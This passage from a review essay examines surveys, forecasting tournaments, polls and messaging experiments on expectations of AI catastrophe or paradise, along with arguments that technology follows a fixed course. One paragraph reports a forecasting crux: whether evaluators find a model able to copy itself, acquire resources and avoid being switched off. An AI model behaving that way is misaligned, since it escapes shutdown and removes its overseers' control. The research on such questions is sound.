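| A, polarised | Five say 95% catastrophe and 5% paradise; five say the opposite | 50% |
| B, ambivalent | All ten say 50% catastrophe and 50% paradise | 50% |
| C, neither | All ten say 50% catastrophe and 50% an ordinary future | 50% |

Individual answers are enough to distinguish A from B, but distinguishing B from C takes a further question about good outcomes, which many surveys leave out. Group B has no camps, yet every member accepts the either/or framing, since none of them expects anything in between. So evidence of ambivalence counts against two camps, but it doesn't show that people expect a moderate future.

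### AI researchers

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran the largest survey of specialists, writing to people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports answers from 2,778 of them. One question asked them to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes of human-level AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction).

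About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these net optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the net pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. This ambivalence contrasts with the interviews by Anthis and colleagues, in which people who work with AI tended to talk about either benefits or risks. People may stress one side in conversation but still assign some probability to the other when filling in a survey.

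Grace and colleagues also asked about extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, in four different wordings, and gave each participant two of them. On every wording, a majority put the chance at 5% or more, and between 38% and 51% put it at 10% or more. For one wording, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. With half the answers at 5% or lower, the other half must have averaged at least 27% to produce that mean. Some researchers were far more worried than most, but we can't tell from the median and mean whether they formed a separate cluster or the upper end of a continuous range.

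About 85% of the invited researchers didn't take part, and their views are unknown. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the figures are too high. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an idea of how strong self-selection can be. It reports answers to nearly the same question from people at a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, their mean estimate was 50.5%, about three times that of the researchers. Self-selection may not explain the whole difference, because the audience had also seen two more years of AI progress and chose from ranges instead of writing a number.

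In a newer survey of what researchers want done, more than half of those questioned favour slowing or stopping the development of the most capable systems (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). Someone who thinks catastrophe has a 5% chance, and who also expects AI to cure diseases, could sensibly want to go more slowly, so this result isn't evidence that half of them expect doom.

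### What a stated probability means

People who work on AI safety often call their estimate of the probability of catastrophe "P(doom)". In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) remarks that the term has suddenly become mainstream, and cites Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%. Harford suspects that such numbers are made up.

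A good experiment supports his view. In an earlier study, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how well people predict, asked members of the public for the chance that humanity goes extinct by 2100. People who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. Others saw examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million. The first median is 750,000 times the second. Many people apparently write 5% to mean "small", so the public's answers about very unlikely events are a poor guide to the size of the risk people have in mind.

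Definitions cause trouble even among people who are used to probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting events such as elections and wars). According to its report *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, in 2026 it asked the panel about a catastrophe that AI directly causes and that kills more than 10% of the world's population. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the experts saw a 0.3% chance of AI causing a catastrophe by 2030, rising to 2% by 2050, and sets these figures beside a 25% chance of extinction that it attributes to Dario Amodei.

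The estimates differ partly because they cover different outcomes. In September 2025, Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. A dictatorship that nobody can overthrow would fit that description even if it killed relatively few people, but it wouldn't meet the panel's definition of a catastrophe. Some real disagreement probably remains, but the gap between 2% and 25% doesn't measure it.

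A result from the same panel shows how easily survey findings can be misreported. In 2025, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030 and asked what share of the panel would eventually pick each description as the best match. On average, the experts expected 23% to pick "rapid". The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but an expected share of votes is not the probability of an outcome. A candidate who is forecast to get 55% of the vote, for example, has a much better than 55% chance of winning. The institute corrected the wording after outside criticism and acknowledged this in a note on *Introducing LEAP*, its post about the panel.

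Stated probabilities still have some value. Someone who says 20% and someone who says 0.1% clearly disagree about something, even if neither could defend the exact figure, and it is useful to find out what.

### Why forecasters disagree

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 people, and rewarded accuracy and persuasive arguments. On average, the AI experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3% and the superforecasters at 0.38%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024). Months of argument changed few minds, and one suspected reason was that the participants had never properly engaged with the other side.

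The institute tested that suspicion in April and May 2023. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited eleven "concerned" experts and eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks the participants read, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

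The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Several people who changed their forecasts gave reasons other than the arguments they had heard, such as politicians' new attention to AI after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap.

Both the sceptics and the concerned group expect AI to become powerful, so that question does not explain their disagreement about extinction. The sceptics put a 90% chance on AI outperforming people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group put it at 88%. But the sceptics saw much greater obstacles to such a system ending humanity. They thought that killing everyone would be hard, that machines would lag in physical skills, and that people might decide not to deploy a powerful AI or find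 it too expensive. They started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the precedent of humans, whose arrival led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents.

The two groups' answers were much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues extended the period to a thousand years and added other bad outcomes to the question, including the death of half the population and a collapse in how people rate their lives.

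| Median probability of at least one bad outcome | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The columns don't add up exactly because each figure is the median answer to a separate question.)

The concerned group's estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics'. Including less extreme disasters cuts the ratio to about five, and extending the period to the next thousand years cuts it to 1.3. The gap in percentage points rises from 20 to 27 and then falls to 10. It moves differently from the ratio because the sceptics' original figure was so close to zero. By both measures, the groups' views of the next thousand years are far more alike than their views of this century.

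These forecasters disagree mainly about how soon and how extreme AI's effects will be, and much less about whether AI is dangerous. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450, and three of the eleven sceptics said it would never happen. Irreversibility also matters to the disagreement, because one of the futures the sceptics described was a major collapse of civilisation from which humanity recovers. Many sceptics considered their own forecasts of existential catastrophe worryingly high, and one participant wrote that a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying are both "too damn high" and that the policy should be the same for either.

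The participants also looked for events by 2030 that would bring the two groups' estimates closer. One of the best was a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar body that a model can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Such a finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate of existential catastrophe tenfold, to 1%. If there were no such finding, the concerned group would worry less. But even learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average. Each group said it would learn most if people it already trusted were to change their minds, superforecasters for the sceptics and AI safety researchers for the concerned group.

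Rosenberg and colleagues chose the 22 people in this study because they disagreed strongly, so the sample is polarised by design and can't show how many experts belong to either group. The study is useful for showing why the two groups' estimates differ so much.

Events since then give some evidence about whose judgement to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 2022 participants on 38 questions settled by mid-2025 and found that experts and superforecasters did equally well overall. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares AI forecasts with eighteen months of actual progress and finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

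That record is evidence against the sceptics' presumption of slow change. It bears less on their doubts about extinction, since they already expected very capable AI within the century. The superforecasters on the institute's current panel no longer expect slower progress than the experts do. In the survey behind *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both groups estimated when AI would outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that this happens this century. The median estimate was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

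### The American public

Most of the recent polls come from the United States, and they agree closely on the pace of AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, which interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. Of these, 64% said AI in the country was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and a quarter at about the right pace. In February, the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had found 63% for "too quickly", 2% for "too slowly" and 19% for "about the right pace", with 16% not sure.

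No large group of the public wants AI to move faster, as there would be if the public were split into two camps. Democrats and Republicans differ somewhat, though the size of the gap is uncertain. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast, a gap of 22 points. A few months earlier, YouGov (2026) had found 71% and 66%, a gap of only five. Republicans may have changed their minds over the summer, or the two pollsters may have reached different people or worded the question differently. In both polls, a majority of each party wanted AI to go more slowly. Labow adds that Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to want the government to make human control of AI a priority. They differed more over the environment and competition with other countries.

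A poll can also create two camps by offering only two answers. In December 2025 Fox News reported that eight in ten voters favoured developing AI carefully to manage the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries such as China. The poll had no option for people who think the present pace is about right, roughly a fifth to a quarter of respondents in the other polls.

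Pew's regular question about feelings does include a middle answer. People can say that the growing use of AI in everyday life leaves them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally excited and concerned. In June 2026, 9% of 3,488 adults were more excited, 52% were more concerned and 37% were equally both (Pew Research Center, 2026). The figures had hardly changed in a year. The 37% is the closest these polls come to measuring ambivalence, but it is not a count of people who expect both great benefit and great harm, because someone who finds AI mildly useful and mildly annoying would choose the same answer as someone who expects it either to cure cancer or to end civilisation.

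Other surveys asked about hopes and fears separately. In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that 48% ranked curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes for AI, and 64% feared that it would take people's jobs. Those shares add up to 112%, so at least 12% must have given both answers, and the true overlap is probably much larger. But because respondents were asked to rank three hopes, some may have named hopes they don't expect to come true.

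Anthropic also had a version of its own model, Claude, interview 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries over one week in December. *What 81,000 people want from AI* concludes that hope and alarm coexisted within each person rather than dividing people into camps. One lawyer in Israel, for example, saved time by having AI review contracts but worried about losing the ability to read them alone. The participants were all Claude users who agreed to be interviewed by an AI, so they can't represent everyone, and people who hate AI are probably underrepresented.

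People also judge AI differently across areas of life. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in March that a growing number of Americans saw more harm than good in AI's effects on daily life and education, but that Americans were divided about health care. Seven in ten expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes an October survey of more than 7,300 adults, which found that people expected AI to make the economy grow without adding jobs. The survey's index of overall sentiment stood at 42 out of 100, which is negative but far from despair. These expectations are mixed, and most concern ordinary things rather than extinction or paradise.

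### How far AI's makers differ from the public

If there are two camps, they are most likely the people who build AI and everyone else. For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked US adults and Anthropic staff mostly the same questions in August 2026. Of the staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, while only 5% of US workers thought so about their own work.

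In both groups, however, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The researchers then fed each person's answers into an economic model. A Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the results and the sample sizes, 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees. The public's median answers implied that the US economy would grow by 5.4% in 2030, and the employees' implied 17.1%. The US economy has usually grown by 2 or 3% a year in recent decades, so even the public's answers imply unusually fast growth.

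The two groups thus seem to agree about how AI affects work but disagree about how soon and how far it will do so, much as the concerned and sceptical forecasters did. However, employees of a single AI company are hardly typical of experts. They have better information about the technology and a financial interest in its success.

### Whether people think AI's course can change

Polls measure what people want much more than what they think is possible. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* describes Americans as anxious about AI while seeing its expansion as "all but inevitable", and cites an Ipsos poll in which 63% said products using AI make them nervous. But people can expect AI to spread and still believe that someone could prevent it.

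The demand for government action is weak evidence that people think AI's course can still be changed. Eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC survey wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, and they would have little reason to ask for this if they thought it was hopeless. But 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, and people can want a policy they never expect to see. A survey could separate a belief in inevitability from a low opinion of politicians by asking the 64% who think AI is moving too fast whether anyone could slow it down, and whether anyone will.

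## Experiments on what these messages do to people

Survey experiments can test whether a message changes people's minds. Researchers assign texts to people at random and compare their answers afterwards. Polls can't show this effect, because people choose what they read. Someone who fears AI and reads articles about extinction may have been afraid before reading them.

Critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms, or frightens them into doing nothing. Campaigners hope it builds support for regulation. Claims that AI's course is inevitable supposedly make people resigned to it. Researchers have tested some of these effects far more than others, and know most about distraction.

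### Distraction from present harms

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people, recruited through a website that pays research participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered all three, filing their hypotheses before collecting the data.

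Participants in three of the four groups read five news headlines, each with a short opening text. One group's headlines presented AI as a catastrophic risk, another's described its present effects on society, and the third's described its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The table compares the group that read about catastrophe with the group that read nothing. The adjusted p-value is the probability of getting a change at least that large by chance, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests some results will look statistically significant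 by chance alone.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
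| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity for catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, or 6 to 7% of its range. Six of the seven results for immediate harms also rose, though only one rise was clearly more than chance. If people had only a fixed amount of concern to divide among risks, their ratings of immediate harms should have fallen.

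The exception was in the second experiment, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, with an adjusted p-value just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The larger third experiment did not reproduce this drop. Its figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for the difference, so a drop of 0.42 would be surprising there. Overall, the evidence is against the idea that reading about catastrophe distracts people from immediate harms, but it can't exclude a small effect.

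In every group of the third experiment, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. They rated the impact of both about equally, which is surprising if they had human extinction in mind. Perhaps they rated the impact of biased software and job losses so high that a ten-point scale left little room for anything worse.

Distraction could still occur in institutions, since regulators have limited staff and parliaments have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, points out that Hoes and Gilardi leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI have made documented harms less visible. To test this, researchers would need budgets and legislative records instead of questionnaires.

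### Whether talk of extinction makes people act

People can accept that a danger is real and still do nothing about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons to expect this response to the risk of extinction: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they can't relate to their own lives.

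In an October 2025 experiment, 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, a participant saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk came last. Even among people aged 18 to 24, existential risk ranked only fourth of the six.

This result is useful to a campaigner who must choose one slogan, but it is weak evidence of paralysis. The method ranks messages against one another, so the lowest-ranked message might still move people more than no message would. Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group that read no message, and they didn't observe whether anyone acted. They also didn't test their three psychological explanations separately.

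A randomised trial of 3,467 British adults, run by the Social Change Lab in March 2026, produced a similar ranking. Participants read about one of several harms, and the trial measured their willingness to act afterwards. The post *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) reports index scores of 100 for environmental damage, 58 for job losses and 14 for extinction. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index is relative to the strongest theme, so the 14 probably doesn't mean that 14% of readers would act. Over a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, and anger was the only emotion that predicted action. Environmental harms may have scored highest partly because a data centre has an identifiable owner to be angry with.

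The post also compares the roughly 300 people at a London protest against extinction risk with the more than 1,800 signatures against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. But signing a petition takes far less time than joining a march, so the comparison is weak evidence of which cause moves people more.

Hearing the argument at greater length can change some people's minds. At the Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes, discussed objections with a physicist for about 35, and then took questions. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it. Of the 15 who knew little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts,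 two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority also rose, from 73% to 85%, so greater fear did not make this audience stop caring. But the study had no comparison group, 40 people answered only the first survey, and Soares, the speaker, also co-authored the study.

### Hopeful, fearful and balanced messages

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, compared fearful, hopeful and mixed messages. In October and early November 2024, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, some of whom read a fictitious politician's statement about what automation and AI would do to the economy. The politician promised higher productivity and new jobs in the optimistic version, predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions in the pessimistic version,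 and called the future uncertain in the balanced version, which combined the other two. Among those who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions.

| Statement | Wanting politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant change |
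| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |

The pessimistic statement increased support for intervention without making people less willing to sign petitions, which counts against the idea that pessimism paralyses people, at least where the threat is to jobs. The balanced statement did make people less willing to sign, but nearly all of the fall came from the petition in favour of promoting the technology. The result is therefore less discouraging than it may seem for anyone who wants to replace the either/or framing with something more moderate.

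The statements also brought people's views closer together. The optimistic one reduced demand for intervention only among people who were initially pessimistic, and the other two raised concern about job losses mostly among those who were initially optimistic. Hearing strong messages from both sides need not polarize the public, though people outside an experiment can avoid messages they dislike.

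Dramatic promises may not be the most persuasive either. *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), a report by the consultancy Teneo on winning support for AI in Britain, describes a randomised survey of 2,004 adults. Promises of practical improvements in the National Health Service, such as shorter waiting times, persuaded them more than grand visions of how AI might transform society. This held across age groups and political divides.

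Telling people that transformative AI is close seems to have surprisingly little effect. Political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave 2,440 American adults forecasts that placed its arrival at various dates between 2026 and 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about their jobs, but barely altered their support for measures such as retraining and did not change when they expected job losses to happen. Many participants may not have believed the forecast, so the experiment can't show how people behave once they are convinced that the change is close.

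### Accepting what seems settled

The claim of inevitability differs from the other claims because it is about whether resisting has any point. The most relevant experiments come from psychology and were not about AI.

Psychologists had two conflicting theories about how people react to losing a freedom. In one, people rationalise the loss, persuading themselves that it isn't so bad. In the other, called reactance, they resent the restriction and value the lost freedom more. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that the reaction depends on whether the restriction is certain.

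In one experiment, 76 students read that lower speed limits would make cities safer. One group also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. Another read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with students who read only about safety, those told the law was certain liked lower limits more, and those told it was probable liked them less. Both effects appeared only among students who drove often.

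In the second experiment, 258 Americans read about a ban on using a phone while driving. Those who thought the ban was certain said that using a phone at the wheel mattered less to them, while those who thought it might still fail said it mattered more, even when they read that the chance of failure was small. Neither reaction appeared when the ban was to apply in India. This helps rule out the explanation that people had merely taken a firm government decision as a sign that the policy was good.

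*Sour Grapes Sweet Lemons* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) had argued that people find events more desirable the likelier they seem. On that view, a ban that was very likely but not certain should already have gained some acceptance, but in these experiments it provoked resistance. The samples were small, however, with about 25 people per group in the first experiment and 32 in the second, and the evidence for resistance in the first fell just short of statistical significance. Reactions also depend on attention. *Response to restrictive policies* (Laurin, Kay and colleagues, 2013) found that people also reacted favourably to a restriction when nothing drew their attention to it, or when they noticed it but had too much else on their minds.

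Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, then studied real changes as they took effect. In San Francisco, people surveyed on the Tuesday after a ban on selling plastic water bottles began were more favourable to it than people surveyed on the Tuesday before. In Ontario, smokers estimated how much of their smoking they did in various places before a smoking ban covering parks and restaurant patios began. Those asked again after the ban took effect gave lower figures for how much they had smoked in those places before it. Those asked again just before the ban did not revise their figures.

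The third study followed Americans through Donald Trump's first inauguration. Their attitudes to his presidency were warmer in the three days afterwards than before. *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that this was true even of people who had preferred another candidate or thought he performed badly at the ceremony. The shift seemed to depend on how real the presidency had come to feel.

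These changes happened within days, so they don't show how long the acceptance lasts. Acceptance also varies by issue. Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* mentions that support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court's *Roe v. Wade* decision, but that attitudes shifted less after the court legalised same-sex marriage. One of the older theories behind this research is cognitive dissonance. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) discusses the failure of the largest multi-laboratory attempt to reproduce one of its classic effects. That attempt did not test Laurin's own findings, but it is a reason to want larger replications of them.

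The findings would apply to AI only if people saw it as affecting them personally and believed its course was settled, which takes more than hearing an executive say so. If they thought there was even a small chance of stopping it, the 2012 experiments suggest they would resist it. Mechanize's claim that full automation is inevitable could therefore win over people who believe it and strengthen opposition among those who only half believe it.

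AI enters people's lives gradually and may never have a clear starting date, as a new law or a presidency does. Some outcomes may also be too terrible to accept. Laurin and colleagues suggest that people might not rationalise a sudden law requiring the state to arrange all marriages, and human extinction is far worse. People seem more likely to accept milder changes, such as having to deal with a chatbot instead of a clerk.

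Laurin measured rationalisation, which is also different from resignation. A person who rationalises a change starts to like it, while a resigned person still dislikes it but stops trying to prevent it. Pew found that feelings about AI in daily life hardly changed in a year, which gives no sign of growing approval, but the public could still be resigned.

Researchers could test this directly by adapting an experiment described in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). Participants read about AI handling tasks such as tax and welfare, and some also read a warning that the state could become too dependent on it. The researchers measured participants' support for this use of AI and their sense of control. A new version could describe the same change as certain, very likely or undecided, then ask people whether they like it and whether they would do anything to stop it.

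### From one reading to years of coverage

The effects of a short text can fade quickly. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their participants again about two months later and found no remaining difference between the groups in their demand for intervention. Years of headlines might have a lasting effect through repetition, or people might stop noticing them. By 2024 many participants, including those in the groups that read nothing, had probably already seen killer machines in films and warnings of extinction in the news, so the experiments measured the effect of one more message.

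Stated intentions are also a poor guide to behaviour. About 43% of Battiston and colleagues' participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% signed it on the website. The survey company allowed the link to appear only at the end of the questionnaire, which may explain part of the gap. The researchers couldn't match signatures to the statements people had read, so they don't know which statement led to more signatures.

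Voting and buying are even further removed from people's opinions about AI. A voter who wants AI regulated may care more about rents, and a worker who fears for her job may pay for a chatbot to keep up with her colleagues. Researchers could follow the same people for years and record what they read, how they vote and which AI products they buy. But those people would be choosing their own reading, which is the problem random assignment is meant to solve.

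## Arguments that technology follows a fixed course

The case for Mechanize's claim that full automation is inevitable rests on several arguments, most of them much older than AI. Some concern the discovery of a technique, some its deployment (how widely people use it), and some its consequences for society. They also cover very different spans of time, and an argument that something will arrive within a few centuries is little help to a government deciding what to do in the next ten years.

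### Simultaneous invention

On a single day in February 1876, the US patent office received papers describing a telephone from both Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, hours apart. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. It includes calculus, natural selection and sunspots, which four astronomers found in 1611. Ogburn concluded that inventions depend heavily on the existing stock of knowledge and tools. Once people had both boats and steam engines, somebody was very likely to build a steamboat.

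The list leaves out everything that only one person invented, but Ogburn had a good answer to that objection. Once an invention is widely known, nobody has a reason to invent it again, so the fact that only one person invented something doesn't prove that nobody else would have. A list like this also can't show how many possible inventions everybody missed.

In 1963, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price used an orchard to explain the problem. Suppose 1,000 blindfolded people each reach at random for one of 1,000 apples. On average, nobody touches about 368 of the apples, one person touches 368, and two or more people touch 264. More than a third of the apples can therefore remain untouched even when many people reach for the same ones. In general, with m people per apple, the share left untouched is about e^(−m). With 2,000 people, about 135 apples are left untouched, and with 5,000,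 about 7.

Simultaneous invention is good evidence that a discovery seldom depends on one person and that a long search by many people will probably succeed. It is much weaker evidence about what will happen in any particular decade. Even a published discovery can go largely unused for decades. Gregor Mendel presented his laws of heredity in 1865, but biologists barely used his work before three botanists arrived at similar results in 1900.

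The gap between a technology becoming feasible and someone building it may be shorter in AI. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now works on safety and governance at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that the price of computing sets a time window for many breakthroughs. He said researchers couldn't try important ideas about neural networks until computing was cheap enough, and once it is very cheap, any PhD student can try them. For example, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, the founders of Mechanize, estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model in 2022. But computing power on that scale exists partly because companies chose to pay for it, so people have some control over when the window opens.

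### A fixed order of steps

In "Do Machines Make History?" (1967), the economist Robert Heilbroner took up Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill produces a society with a feudal lord, and the steam-mill one with an industrial capitalist. Heilbroner asked whether machines arrive in a fixed order and whether each kind brings a particular kind of society.

Heilbroner largely accepted that technologies develop in a fixed order. A society can't build nuclear power stations before it has mastered electricity, because it needs both the knowledge and an industry able to make the parts. James Watt's steam engine, for example, leaked badly until John Wilkinson found a way to bore accurate cylinders. He also pointed to simultaneous invention, the rarity of inventions far ahead of their time, and the success of some technical forecasts.

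This argument is about the order of discovery. The order limits what people can discover next, but it doesn't make them pursue it or determine when they will. Some discoveries can also happen in a different order. Dafoe's example is the seat belt, which engineers could have had ready before cars became common. Developing protective technologies before dangerous ones is called differential technological development. Dafoe thinks it is important but difficult, because someone has to find two workable paths that others aren't already pursuing, and then predict where each leads.

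Heilbroner thought machines shape society most strongly in a particular historical period, when market economies have released the forces of technical change but public institutions for guiding them are still weak. On that view, technological determinism partly reflects weak institutions, which people can strengthen.

Smooth trends also seem to support the idea of a fixed course. The number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly every two years for decades, through recessions and changes of management, a pattern known as Moore's law. But *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) points out that people have trusted such curves too much, both when predicting continued growth and when predicting a plateau. In the early twentieth century, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal production and expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.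 Theodore Modis, a critic of exponential forecasts, fitted internet use in the early 2000s to a curve that levels off and expected growth to stop at around 72%. Internet use in the United States is now about 92%.

### Bostrom's completion conjecture

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is broader than either of these arguments. According to the conjecture, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, unless research and development effectively cease. In Price's orchard, this would mean that people will touch every important apple if they keep reaching long enough.

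The conjecture is plausible, but "eventually" could mean thousands of years. It also covers only what people will be able to do, not whether they will do it. The Soviet Union designed a bomb of about 100 megatons but tested it at half that power, and nobody has set off a more powerful explosion since.

Bostrom does not treat the transformation of humanity as certain either. According to Fisher and Severini, he wrote in 2009 that it requires technological trends to continue and superintelligence to be possible, and that both are likely but not guaranteed. He also favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which would be pointless if their order and timing did not matter.

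The conjecture implies that if one technology is permanently banned but research continues everywhere else, somebody will eventually obtain the forbidden capability anyway. This assumes that some group will always have both a motive and the freedom to go ahead, and Dafoe offers a reason why one might.

### Competition between groups

In a 2015 article, Dafoe proposed a mechanism he calls military–economic adaptationism. People may choose their technologies freely at first, but their way of life needs resources to survive and must withstand its neighbours. If one group adopts a technology that makes it richer or stronger, the others must eventually adopt it too or lose resources and power to that group. Some historians had argued that technology merely opens a door, but Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

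Groups can feel this pressure without losing a war. Governments can imagine defeat and reform beforehand, much as aircraft designers test wings in wind tunnels instead of waiting for planes to crash.

Dafoe's main example is Japan, which restricted firearms and most foreign contact for about two centuries under the Tokugawa shoguns. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade. Within about 15 years a new government had taken power, and it set out to learn Western industrial methods. The example supports Dafoe's claim that outsiders can end a society's choice to restrict technology. But it also shows that such a choice can last two centuries, which is a very long time for AI policy. The sea protected Japan, but it would help much less against a rival with better software.

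Dafoe also gives an example of economic pressure. Britain long relied on small local power stations, which suited its tradition of local control, until they became too expensive. Dafoe dates the change to the Second World War, but Parliament had legislated for a national grid in 1926. Competition over costs may therefore have mattered more here than the threat of invasion.

In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad studied about two hundred years of technology adoption and found that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is spread among more rivals. They argue that governments do this to avoid attack or coercion. This supports the idea that Dafoe's mechanism affects how fast technologies are deployed, but it doesn't show that every country must adopt every useful technology.

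Competition can spread a technology even if most people end up worse off, as critics of full automation fear. Dafoe mentions farming, which spread across the world although the evidence suggests it made the typical person less healthy for thousands of years.

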